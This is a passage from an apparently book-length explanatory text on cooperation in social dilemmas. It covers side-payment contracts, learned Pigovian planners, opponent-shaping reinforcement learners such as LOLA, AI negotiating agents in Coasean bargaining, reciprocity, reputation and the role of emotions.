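Varian's players may offer only a flat sum for the other's cooperation. In 2005, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which players can promise any payment they like, depending on what both of them do. Each promise binds the player who makes it and needs nobody's consent. Jackson and Wilkie found that in some games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players may fail to reach an efficient outcome even if they know everything and contracts cost nothing.

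To see why, suppose the payoff for defecting alone on the lake rises from 3 to 3.5, and the firms have exchanged promises that lead both to cooperate and earn 2 each. Firm A can do better by promising instead to hand back whatever B pays it, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects. A now prefers to defect. B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A ends up with 3.5 − 1.1 = 2.4, which is more than 2.

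B can do the same to A. Either firm can secure almost 2.5 for itself by reducing the payment towards 1, whatever the other has promised. Mutual cooperation yields only 4 in total, so the firms can't both get 2.5, and no pair of promises that produces mutual cooperation is stable.

In the original lake game, the same trick would earn A just under 3 − 1 = 2, so A gains nothing. The trick is profitable when a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. In the lake game, and in every game of the form u_i = 1 + bp_j − cp_i, these two gains are equal.

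A contract that both must sign removes the problem. Suppose A proposes a contract, B can accept or reject it, and neither can add promises afterwards. If B rejects it, they play the original game and get 1 each. A therefore has to leave B at least 1 and can keep the rest, so A wants the total to be as large as possible. The total is 3.5 under one-sided defection and 4 under mutual cooperation. A will propose mutual cooperation and charge B a signing fee of almost 1, which leaves A with nearly 3 and B with just over 1. The outcome is efficient, and A gets almost all the gain.

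### A planner that pays learning agents

Reinforcement learners on the lake fail to cooperate because their reward omits the external effect. A designer who controls the rewards can add it. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) used another learner as the designer. This "planning agent" observes the players' actions and hands out extra rewards and punishments. It tries to maximize the sum of the players' original payoffs.

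If the planner could pay any amount, it could give each player a bonus equal to everyone else's reward, and all the players would then have the same goal, to raise the total reward. Learning to set smaller payments is harder. The payments don't count towards the total the planner is trying to raise, so they affect it only later, by changing what the players learn. This delay would make it hard for an ordinary learning algorithm to connect a payment with its effect.

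Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner look one learning step ahead. If it adds *r* to a firm's reward for cooperating on the lake, the slope of the firm's reward with respect to its own *p* changes from −1 to r − 1, and the firm adjusts *p* in proportion to that slope. The two firms' total payoff is 2 + p_A + p_B, which rises by 1 for each unit of *p*. For each firm, the planner multiplies the effect of its payments on the firm's next update by the effect of that update on the total. It then adds these products and adjusts its payments in the direction that increases the total. Here it raises *r*, and the firms begin to cooperate once *r* passes 1.

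*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022), a thesis that extends this work, reports tests on three games. Two players began with a 25 per cent chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 3. The table shows the probability that both players cooperated at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
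|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The last row follows from the games' equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the planner only has to get both players to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players gain by defecting again as soon as the incentives stop, and they gradually return to defecting. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the result varied widely between runs. A temporary subsidy can therefore solve a coordination problem, but not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

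A permanent planner need not be expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become rare, so its payments per round fell towards zero. Similarly, a credible fine costs the police little to administer when hardly anyone breaks the rule.

These results relied on the planner knowing exactly how each player's expected reward depended on its behaviour. When the planner had to estimate this from play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the average payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. Full cooperation adds only 4 to the players' joint payoff in that game, so the payments equalled most of the possible gain. A planner that could only move rewards from one player to another still reached 91.4 per cent mutual cooperation.

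Baumann also tried a harder environment, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a three-by-three grid collecting coins. An agent gets 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking the other agent's coin therefore has the same private gain and external harm as going without a filter on the lake. Over 250,000 episodes, the planner produced somewhat more cooperation than if both agents had grabbed every coin, but never full cooperation. Results differed greatly among the five runs, and in one run an agent ended up much worse off than if both had been greedy. Baumann suspects that the planner was sometimes rewarding or punishing the collection of any coin, whatever its colour.

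That suspicion points to a general difficulty with learned taxes, which is that the planner has to discover the external effect before it can set the right tax on it. *LOPT* (2023, "Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax") addresses sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps in a simulated world where the external effect isn't given by an explicit term like 2p_j. If an agent eats an apple now and fewer apples grow later, a tax on eating has to reflect other agents' losses many steps later, which also depend on what everyone does in between.

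### Contracts between learning agents

A planner needs authority over everyone's rewards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell instead let the agents agree on contracts among themselves in *Get It in Writing* (2022). Their worked example is the lake game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. One agent proposes that any agent who defects pays the other 1.5. The payoffs under this contract are those in the table for s = 1.5 above, minus 3. If either agent rejects the contract, they play the original game. Both accept, because cooperation under the contract gives each agent 1 more than mutual defection without it.

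Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts differ from two earlier designs. In "gifting", an agent may give some of its reward to another at any time. This doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria, since a selfish agent that has already received a benefit has no reason to pay for it. In the other design, agents commit to particular actions, whereas the contracts change only the rewards and leave agents free to act as they like. Commitment attracts only agents that benefit from the resulting actions without payment, so no agent would promise to do an unrewarded job for others.

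If agents can observe the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium provably produces the largest possible total reward. The reasoning is the same as for the signed contract on the lake. The other agents won't accept less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can keep at most the best possible total minus those amounts. The proposer can get exactly that much by offering a contract that heavily penalises any departure from the best joint plan and includes suitable payments on signing. The proposer therefore gets the entire gain from the contract, and the others are no better off than if they had refused.

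The proof also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, an agent may propose a contract mainly to strengthen its own position for when another agent makes a proposal, and the result may be inefficient.

Agents have to learn how to play under a contract before they can tell whether it is worth signing. Early in training they play badly under all contracts, so a proposer may reject a good one because early results under it were poor. Christoffersen and colleagues' algorithm, MOCA, separates the two tasks. For the first nine-tenths of training, it imposes contracts at random while the agents learn how to act under each and what it is worth to them. It then freezes their behaviour in the game and trains them only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

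The experiments used five games, with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, and removing it earns nothing. The contract pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents split the cost. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and the contract fines agents for picking one from a sparse patch. The other three games were a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a traffic scene.

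In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total payoff for every group size. In Cleanup, Harvest and the traffic scene, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents for their joint benefit, and often much better, because one controller has too many combinations of actions to explore. Agents trained separately did far worse, except in Harvest with two agents, where they did best. Two agents have so much room there that they hardly get in each other's way. In the public goods game, MOCA did worse than both the single controller and contracts trained in the ordinary way.

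The traffic scene is the most informative because it resembles the mill and the fishery. An ambulance loses 100 for every step it spends on the road, while the slower cars ahead of it lose only 1. The cars would have to slow down to let it through and get nothing in return, so an agreement that covered only driving could not benefit everyone. Contracts let the ambulance pay the cars, and they greatly improved the total reward. Side payments can therefore help in cases that fall outside Dawes's definition of a dilemma and that reciprocity could not easily fix, since the cars never need anything from the ambulance.

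These successes owe a lot to the researchers, who designed the contracts by hand. In Harvest, they defined a sparse patch as one where an apple has fewer than four neighbours within a radius of five. The agents had only to settle on the size of the fine. Somebody had already identified the external effect and found a way to measure it, which is often most of the work. The agents also had no way to break a contract, because the program changed their rewards directly. (Contracts between language-model agents, which have to interpret their terms, raise further problems that come up later.)

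### AI agents as cheap negotiators

Coase's theorem assumes that bargaining has no transaction costs, but these are usually high. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents that search, negotiate and transact for people to reduce these costs dramatically in digital markets. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them.

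*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most detailed proposal for dealing with external effects. Its author, Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that constantly bargains for them according to their preferences. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent quotes a high price for diesel lorries to enter, and a lorry's agent either pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the price drops to zero. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition and tell a factory what they would charge to accept its emissions.

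This is plausible for small, frequent effects between a few identifiable parties. Nobody negotiates with a lorry driver today because the conversation would be more trouble than the fumes, and software could remove that obstacle. However, Krier offers an argument for such a system, not a trial of one. Some obstacles to bargaining also have nothing to do with how long it takes.

One obstacle is private information. Suppose a filter is worth 2 to the fishery and costs the mill either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only the mill's owner knows which. The fishery's agent can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it offers 1.5, the mill accepts and the fishery gains 0.5. If it offers just over 0.5, the mill accepts half the time, and the fishery gains about 0.75 on average. A loyal agent makes the lower offer, however fast it is, so half the time the river gets no filter, although one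 would have benefited both sides. A fixed price of 1.75 would solve the problem here, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile, any voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy will miss some deals that would benefit both.

Varian's mechanism doesn't avoid this problem, because it requires firms to know each other's costs. Better agents might reveal some of that information, for example by verifying a mill's accounts, but a mill owner who expects to be paid for a filter has a strong incentive to keep them private.

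Krier describes a version of this problem in which residents demand absurd sums from a developer. He suggests that they form a club in which each privately states a minimum, and software combines the minimums into a single offer at a common price. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because it could only prevent the deal, but a resident can gain if everyone has to agree. Suppose three residents would accept 1, 2 and 3. The common price has to be at least 3, so the third resident's answer sets it. By claiming 4, that resident raises everyone's payment to 4, provided that the developer can afford 12. The club could instead override its most demanding members, but then the deal would no longer be voluntary for them.

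Under his further safeguards, residents who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they claim, and coalitions that block a project would have to compensate those who lose as a result. These rules may well be sensible, but they require an authority that can tax people without their consent, which brings back much of what Pigou proposed.

If the factory has the right to emit and the residents must pay it to stop, each household can free ride. Suppose 10,000 households value cleaner air at £1 each, and the factory would accept £5,000. An agent that serves only its own household will report that the household doesn't mind the smoke, because its £1 is very unlikely to decide the matter and the household will breathe the same air either way. If all the agents do this, the households raise nothing. Musgrave made this objection about taxes in 1939, and making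 communication easier does not remove the problem. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would make each household's contribution count, but a single refusal among 10,000 would then block it. The largest group that Christoffersen and colleagues tested had eight members.

Somebody also has to decide who initially holds the right. Krier accepts that this is a collective choice that agents cannot make, and would start from existing law. He also grants that the choice can change the outcome as well as the distribution. A poor farmer may sell the right to clean air because he needs the cash, and people typically demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. If rights are unclear and anyone can be paid to stop polluting, some people will threaten to pollute in order to be paid.

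Enforcement is easier for some effects than others. Krier suggests that automatic escrow accounts and reputation could secure most small agreements, and that courts could deal with companies that refuse to pay. This works when a sensor can confirm what happened, such as whether a lorry entered a street. It works less well with governments, because no outside body can force a sovereign to keep an agreement, a problem Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It fails with someone who intends to release a pathogen, and Krier leaves that case to the state, since the attacker does not want a deal and could never pay for the damage.

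Finally, the agents may be unequal. Krier expects agents to become cheap enough that rich and poor use equally good ones, as they do with phones, and suggests public vouchers for those who can't afford one. But people with equally good agents would still have unequal budgets, and bargaining gives more weight to those who can pay more. Efficient bargaining can also split the gain unfairly. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, all the agents are equally rational, yet the one that makes the offer takes the whole gain. If a company's agent writes the terms and a customer's agent can only accept or reject them, the customer may end up no better off than without the deal. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make contracts fairer, but warn that this may reduce the total gain.

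## Reciprocity, reputation and agents that learn

Side payments require someone to enforce the promise to pay, but players can enforce reciprocity themselves by ceasing to cooperate with a defector. This threat deters defection only if the players are likely enough to meet again, and we can calculate the required probability for the lake game.

### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose the two firms decide every week whether to run a filter, and after each week there is a probability δ (delta) that they will face each other for another. Firm B cooperates until A defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. The expected number of weeks is 1/(1 − δ). If A always cooperates, it gets 2 every week, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. If A defects from the start, it gets 3 in the first week and 1 in every later week. Cooperating is at least as good if

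2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In the general game u_i = 1 + bp_j − cp_i, the condition is δ ≥ c/b. This doesn't require a long relationship, since at δ = 1/2 the firms expect to meet for only two weeks. The same condition applies to firms that are certain to go on meeting but value next week's payoff at a fraction δ of this week's.

The calculation assumes that the firms don't know which week will be the last. If they know it will be the tenth, both defect in that week, because neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in week nine can then affect week ten, so they defect in week nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. People often cooperate anyway, as Dresher and Flood's two players did for part of their hundred rounds.

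### Tit-for-tat and its mistakes

Grim trigger never cooperates again after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If B plays tit-for-tat, each time A cooperates, A's payoff falls by 1 now and rises by 2 in the next round, if there is one. A therefore does at least as well by cooperating if 2δ ≥ 1. This is the same threshold as for grim trigger, although tit-for-tat punishes a single defection for only one round.

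Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which submitted programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which was the simplest program in both tournaments and won both. It can never outscore a partner, because it defects only after the partner has, but it earned the most total points because so many of its pairings settled into mutual cooperation.

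Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, sort most of the classic strategies into "partners", which are generous and achieve mutual cooperation, and "rivals", which never let the other player outscore them. Partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches, so a tournament scored on total points favours partners, and a knockout might have had a different winner.

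Tit-for-tat works badly when players make errors. Suppose both firms play it and A's filter breaks down for a week. B retaliates the next week, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then keep swapping roles, so each gets 3 and 0 in alternate weeks, an average of 1.5. Another error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough game, the pair spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the errors are, so each firm averages 1.5, the same as if both had decided by tossing a coin.

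One remedy is to forgive some defections. If B forgives with probability *g*, A's cooperation raises the chance of B's cooperation by only 1 − g, so the condition becomes 2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1. With δ = 0.9, B can forgive up to 44 per cent of defections before A does better by defecting. Another remedy is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after 0 or 1. After A's breakdown, both firms defect for one week and then return to cooperation. But a firm using this strategy cooperates every other week with a partner that always defects. In an exhaustive search, Murase and Baek found strategies that are both partners and rivals, including one that did very well in their evolutionary simulations.

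### When partners rarely meet again

Direct reciprocity requires players to remember how each partner treated them. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that this becomes a problem in larger populations. Indirect reciprocity replaces personal memory with reputation, so a player helps those who have helped others.

Suppose firms meet only once, but a cooperative firm knows its partner's record with probability *q* and defects if it knows the partner to be a defector. A defector that meets such a firm gets 3 if its record is unknown and 1 if it is known, or 3 − 2*q* on average. Two cooperative firms get 2 each. Among cooperators, cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if *q* ≥ 1/2, and in general if *q* ≥ *c*/*b*. The calculation uses the payoffs for indirect reciprocity in *Dynamic utility*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation.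 The chance that a partner knows your record plays the same role here as the chance of another round did before. Ito and Tanimoto (2020) recalculated their earlier results in *Correction to 'Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes'* and found that direct and indirect reciprocity have exactly the same payoff matrix.

With q = 0.8, or with δ = 0.8 and payoffs averaged over the rounds, a player's own payoffs are:

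| | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocate** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

Reciprocity has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. A player does better by reciprocating if the partner does too, but always defecting remains an equilibrium, since a lone reciprocator among defectors gets 0.8 while the defectors get 1. In this example, reciprocating becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the population does it. Reciprocity can therefore sustain cooperation, but it doesn't explain how the first quarter of the population came to reciprocate.

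Reputation also requires agreement about what deserves a good reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* separates a social norm into an action rule, which specifies how to treat people of each reputation, and an assessment rule, which specifies how actions change reputations. The assessment rule is harder to get right. If refusing to help a known defector damages a firm's own reputation, firms will be reluctant to refuse, and defectors will go unpunished. Researchers have paid particular attention to the "leading eight" norms. Once the whole population has adopted one of these norms, almost everyone cooperates.

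### Why independent learners defect

In a single round of the lake game, reinforcement learners end up defecting because the slope of each one's payoff in its own cooperation is −1. We might expect repetition to help, but that depends on the partner. Let *x* be the probability that B cooperates after A has cooperated, and *y* the probability that B cooperates after A has defected. If A cooperates with the same probability every week, the slope for A is

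−1 + 2δ(x − y).

This is positive only if *x* − *y* is greater than 1/(2δ), which is at least one half. If B's behaviour starts out random, with *x* and *y* anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of such a large difference is at most one in eight. A therefore usually learns to defect, and B does too, for the same reason. Once both have stopped cooperating, neither gets much experience of what cooperation would bring.

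Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this on the lake game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. (Their results are given here on the lake game's original scale.) Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers set δ at 0.96, far above the threshold of one half, and trained 50 pairs of independent learners. The agents learned to defect after every outcome and averaged 1.02 per round, even though cooperation was an equilibrium they could have played.

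### Dilemmas that take many steps

In the lake example, a firm cooperates by making one choice. In more realistic settings, an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies the terms "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies.

They classify policies by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, then match cooperative and defecting policies against each other and put the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, S from cooperating alone and T from defecting alone. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). The lake game meets all of these conditions. The definition is wider than Dawes's, because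 a Stag Hunt can qualify through fear alone and Chicken through greed alone. The earlier version of Chicken fails only the condition 2R > T + S, because two firms that took turns defecting would average 2.25 each, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, agents attacked often where apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are nearby. The wolves hunted together more as the bonus for doing so rose.

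Both games can produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference the table doesn't show. Leibo and colleagues explain it by the difficulty of the skills involved. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while hunting together is harder than hunting alone, and a larger network can learn the harder skill in each game.

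In both of these games, agents that put more weight on future rewards defected more readily, whereas patient firms in the repeated lake game find it easier to cooperate. Patient agents probably defected more in Gathering because an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later. The agents treated each other as part of the environment, so patience made them better at planning attacks without making them take retaliation into account. Researchers still use games of this type, such as those in the *SocialJax* suite (2025).

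### Agents built to retaliate and forgive

An early fix was to build tit-for-tat into the agents. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained two policies for each game, one to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and the other to maximise only the agent's own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with and without the departure to estimate how much the partner has gained. It adds up these gains, and when the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating.

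They tested it on a five-by-five version of the Coin Game, in which each player is tempted to take the other's coins. The table gives average points per game.

| Strategy | Score when paired with itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
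| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only their agent made cooperation the partner's better choice. The results were similar in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball gently back and forth. Grim trigger failed because it reacted to actions instead of their effects. Two cooperative agents may reach a coin by different routes, but grim trigger treated any unexpected step as a defection and defected from then on.

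Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired their agent with a new, selfish learner in the Coin Game. The learner came to cooperate, and both agents ended up earning more than two selfish learners did. When paired with an agent that always cooperated, the learner exploited it.

These agents reciprocate because their designers programmed them to. The designers also defined cooperation as maximizing the total reward, though they note that other goals would also work, such as rewards that include a dislike of inequality. The agents have to see their partner's actions and practise the game beforehand. A persistent defector can exploit them a little each time they return to cooperation.

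### Learning that shapes the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues wanted reciprocity to emerge from learning. Their method, LOLA, was the first of a family called opponent shaping, where an "opponent" is any other player, even one the agent could cooperate with. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that a LOLA agent maximises its result after the opponent has taken one more learning step, and accounts for how its own behaviour can change that step.

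Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in two agents' policies, one each for simplicity, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes θ₁ by α ∂V₁/∂θ₁, where α is the size of its learning step. A LOLA agent changes it by

α ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where η is the assumed size of the partner's step. The last factor is the effect of agent 1's behaviour on the direction in which agent 2 learns. The factor before it is the effect of agent 2's behaviour on agent 1's reward. In words, the agent asks how it could change its behaviour so that its partner learns something useful to it.

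In a single round on the lake, B's slope is −1 whatever A does, so A cannot influence what B learns and the added term is zero. A can influence it when the game repeats and A can respond to B. Let *x* now be A's own probability of cooperating after B cooperates, and *y* its probability of cooperating after B defects. B's slope is then −1 + 2δ(x − y), so A can make cooperation more attractive to B by raising *x* or lowering *y*. Since B's cooperation benefits A, the added term pushes *x* up and *y* down. The ordinary term pushes both down, because A's own cooperation lowers its payoff. If η is large enough, *x* rises and *y* falls, and A learns tit-for-tat.

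In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, pairs of LOLA agents that could calculate all the slopes exactly played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, against 20.8 per cent for pairs of independent learners. The LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round, close to the maximum of 2 for steady mutual cooperation, and 1.83 when they had to estimate the slopes from samples of play. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's policy parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour. Independent learners took coins of either colour.

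A LOLA agent paired with an independent learner got 1.72 per round, and its partner got 1.46. Both did better than two independent learners, which got about 1 each in this experiment. A more elaborate agent, built to assume that its partner also used LOLA, gained no advantage. Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, so they left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

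### From LOLA to 2026

Much of the work up to 2024 tried to fix LOLA's assumptions. *COLA* (2022) focuses on the inconsistency that arises when two LOLA agents meet, since each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. They behave "arrogantly", each trying to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. LOLA can also move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

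A further weakness is that LOLA considers only the partner's next step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts it with a 2022 method, M-FOS, which treats the partner's whole course of learning as a game in its own right. A slower learner plays this larger game and tries to steer the faster one over many updates. (The 2025 paper itself is about shaping among language models, whose use of repetition and reputation comes up later.)

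Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) at Google found a way to do without this division between fast and slow learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, they trained agents whose policies use the whole history of a game, so that the agents can adapt to a partner during play without changing their parameters. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against simple players whose five probabilities had been drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

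The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the random players or told each agent who its partner was. In both cases, an agent no longer had to work out its partner's strategy from how the partner behaved, and that skill seems to have led to cooperation.

In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents learned to exploit others before they learned to cooperate. The researchers first trained an agent against random players, and it learned to find the best response to each within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but keeps most of the gain. For example, in a long lake game A might cooperate 60 per cent of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects.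 B gets 1.2 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting, so an adaptable B cooperates, and A gets 2.4. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

This is good evidence about how cooperation can arise between two small learning agents in one simple game. Weis and colleagues suggest that the result could carry over to large general-purpose models, which also train on varied material and adapt within a conversation, but they did not test any such models. In their experiment, the same ability to adapt that led two equals to cooperate also left the frozen agent open to extortion. An agent that adapts to its partner but cannot shape its partner's behavior in return may therefore gain little from interacting with it.

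Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied shaping to a larger setting in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. In InvestESG, a simulation of a century of climate investment, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Each company pays for its own efforts, but the reduction in risk benefits all of them.

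As originally designed, the simulation wasn't much of a dilemma. Even very strong incentives to invest in greener companies hardly changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues showed, for a simplified version, that a dilemma arises only when each dollar of spending lowers the risk by an intermediate amount. If the effect is too weak, the spending isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if it is strong enough, a selfish company will spend anyway. They created a dilemma in the full simulation by making the spending 70 times as effective.

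The Advantage Alignment method avoids the second derivatives that LOLA calculates. An action's "advantage" for an agent is how much better the result is than the agent expected. Ordinary learners reinforce actions with a high advantage for themselves. Advantage Alignment adds the other agents' advantages, multiplied by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent therefore favours actions that help others when its own past results have been better than expected, and avoids such actions when its results have been worse.

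In groups of up to ten, these agents produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those rewarded for green investment. Giving every agent the sum of all rewards failed beyond two companies and two investors, probably because an agent could no longer learn which of its actions had affected the total.

The Advantage Alignment agents seem to have done better more by coordinating than by overcoming a temptation to defect. The ordinary learners spent too much on reducing risk, while the Advantage Alignment agents spent less, timed it better and reached the same final level of risk. Duque and colleagues also attribute part of the success to a side effect of training. Early on, an agent's expectations lag behind its improving results, so its results often exceed what it expected, and this leads it to give extra weight to other agents' gains. All the companies also shared one set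 of parameters, and all the investors shared another. Real companies are not copies of one another, so the result is weak evidence of what competing firms would do.

### Hidden actions, large groups and strangers

All these methods depend on players responding to what their partners do. If B notices A's defections only with probability *d* and otherwise assumes that A cooperated, the condition for cooperation becomes δd ≥ 1/2. A 70 per cent chance of another round would be enough if detection were certain, and a 70 per cent chance of detection would be enough if another round were certain. Together they give 0.49, so A does better by defecting. *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018) reviews agents for two-player games with imperfect information. An agent that cannot see its partner's actions might judge them by its own income, but then it may punish the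 other firm when bad weather caused the loss.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups, even when all players can observe each other's actions. In the three-player fund described earlier, grim trigger has the same threshold as in the lake example. A contributor gets 1.5 per round, and a defector gets 2 once and 1 from then on, so contributing is at least as good as defecting if δ ≥ 1/2. But suppose each player defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. With two players, the chance that someone defects in a given round is about 2 per cent. With a hundred players it is 63 per cent, and under grim trigger cooperation collapses almost at once. The group could ignore small numbers of defections, but then each player could defect and expect no punishment.

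When people deal with each other in pairs, reputation lets them refuse to help a defector without hurting anyone else. But if they share a lake, withholding cooperation would hurt the cooperators too, so they need a separate way to punish defectors. Angry people will often punish defectors even when it leaves them worse off.

Even cooperative agents can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that any two cooperative policies work well together and split the gains in the same way. This assumption holds in the Coin Game, where cooperative players take only coins of their own colour, but it fails in a game where the best joint plan is to take turns and both agents have learned with other partners to go first.

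## How emotions sustain cooperation

Reciprocity sustains cooperation on the lake if a firm has at least an even chance of meeting its partner again, or of meeting new partners who know its record. But people also cooperate with strangers they don't expect to see again, and some will pay to punish a stranger who has cheated. Biologists and economists have attributed both behaviours to emotions that move people to act against their immediate interest.

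### Binding oneself without a contract

Trivers (1971), in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, modelled how natural selection could favour people who exchange favours and work against those who take favours without returning them. He argued that the model could explain many human feelings as adaptations that regulate the exchange, among them gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, guilt and "moralistic aggression", or anger at cheats. Gratitude leads people to return a favour, anger leads them to punish someone who doesn't, and guilt leads a cheat to make amends before the partner gives up. (Friendship is also on his list. Attachments that grow out of repeated exchange come up in the next section.)

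Guilt can help restore cooperation after a mistake. If two firms on the lake play tit-for-tat and A's filter breaks down, they go on retaliating in alternate weeks. But if A's owner feels guilty and accepts B's retaliation as deserved, A gets 0 that week and does not retaliate, and from the following week both get 2 again. In *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, O'Connor (2016) uses models of evolving strategies to argue that guilt can benefit the individuals who feel it, and not only their group, by causing behaviour such as apology. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note that even anonymous people known to have breached a partner's trust often regain it with a promise or an apology, although these messages are free.

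All this concerns partners who deal with each other more than once. A second line of thought, which began with the economist Thomas Schelling, explains how emotions could matter even in a single meeting. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) illustrates it with a general who burns the bridges behind his own army. Knowing that the army cannot retreat, the enemy may retreat instead. Similarly, a merchant can get a loan by signing a contract under which the law will punish a failure to repay. Both gain by giving up an option, because doing so changes how other people act.

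Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can bind people in much the same way. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises Frank's view that guilt restrains people from cheating even when they would gain from it, and anger moves them to punish a cheat even when doing so would leave them worse off.

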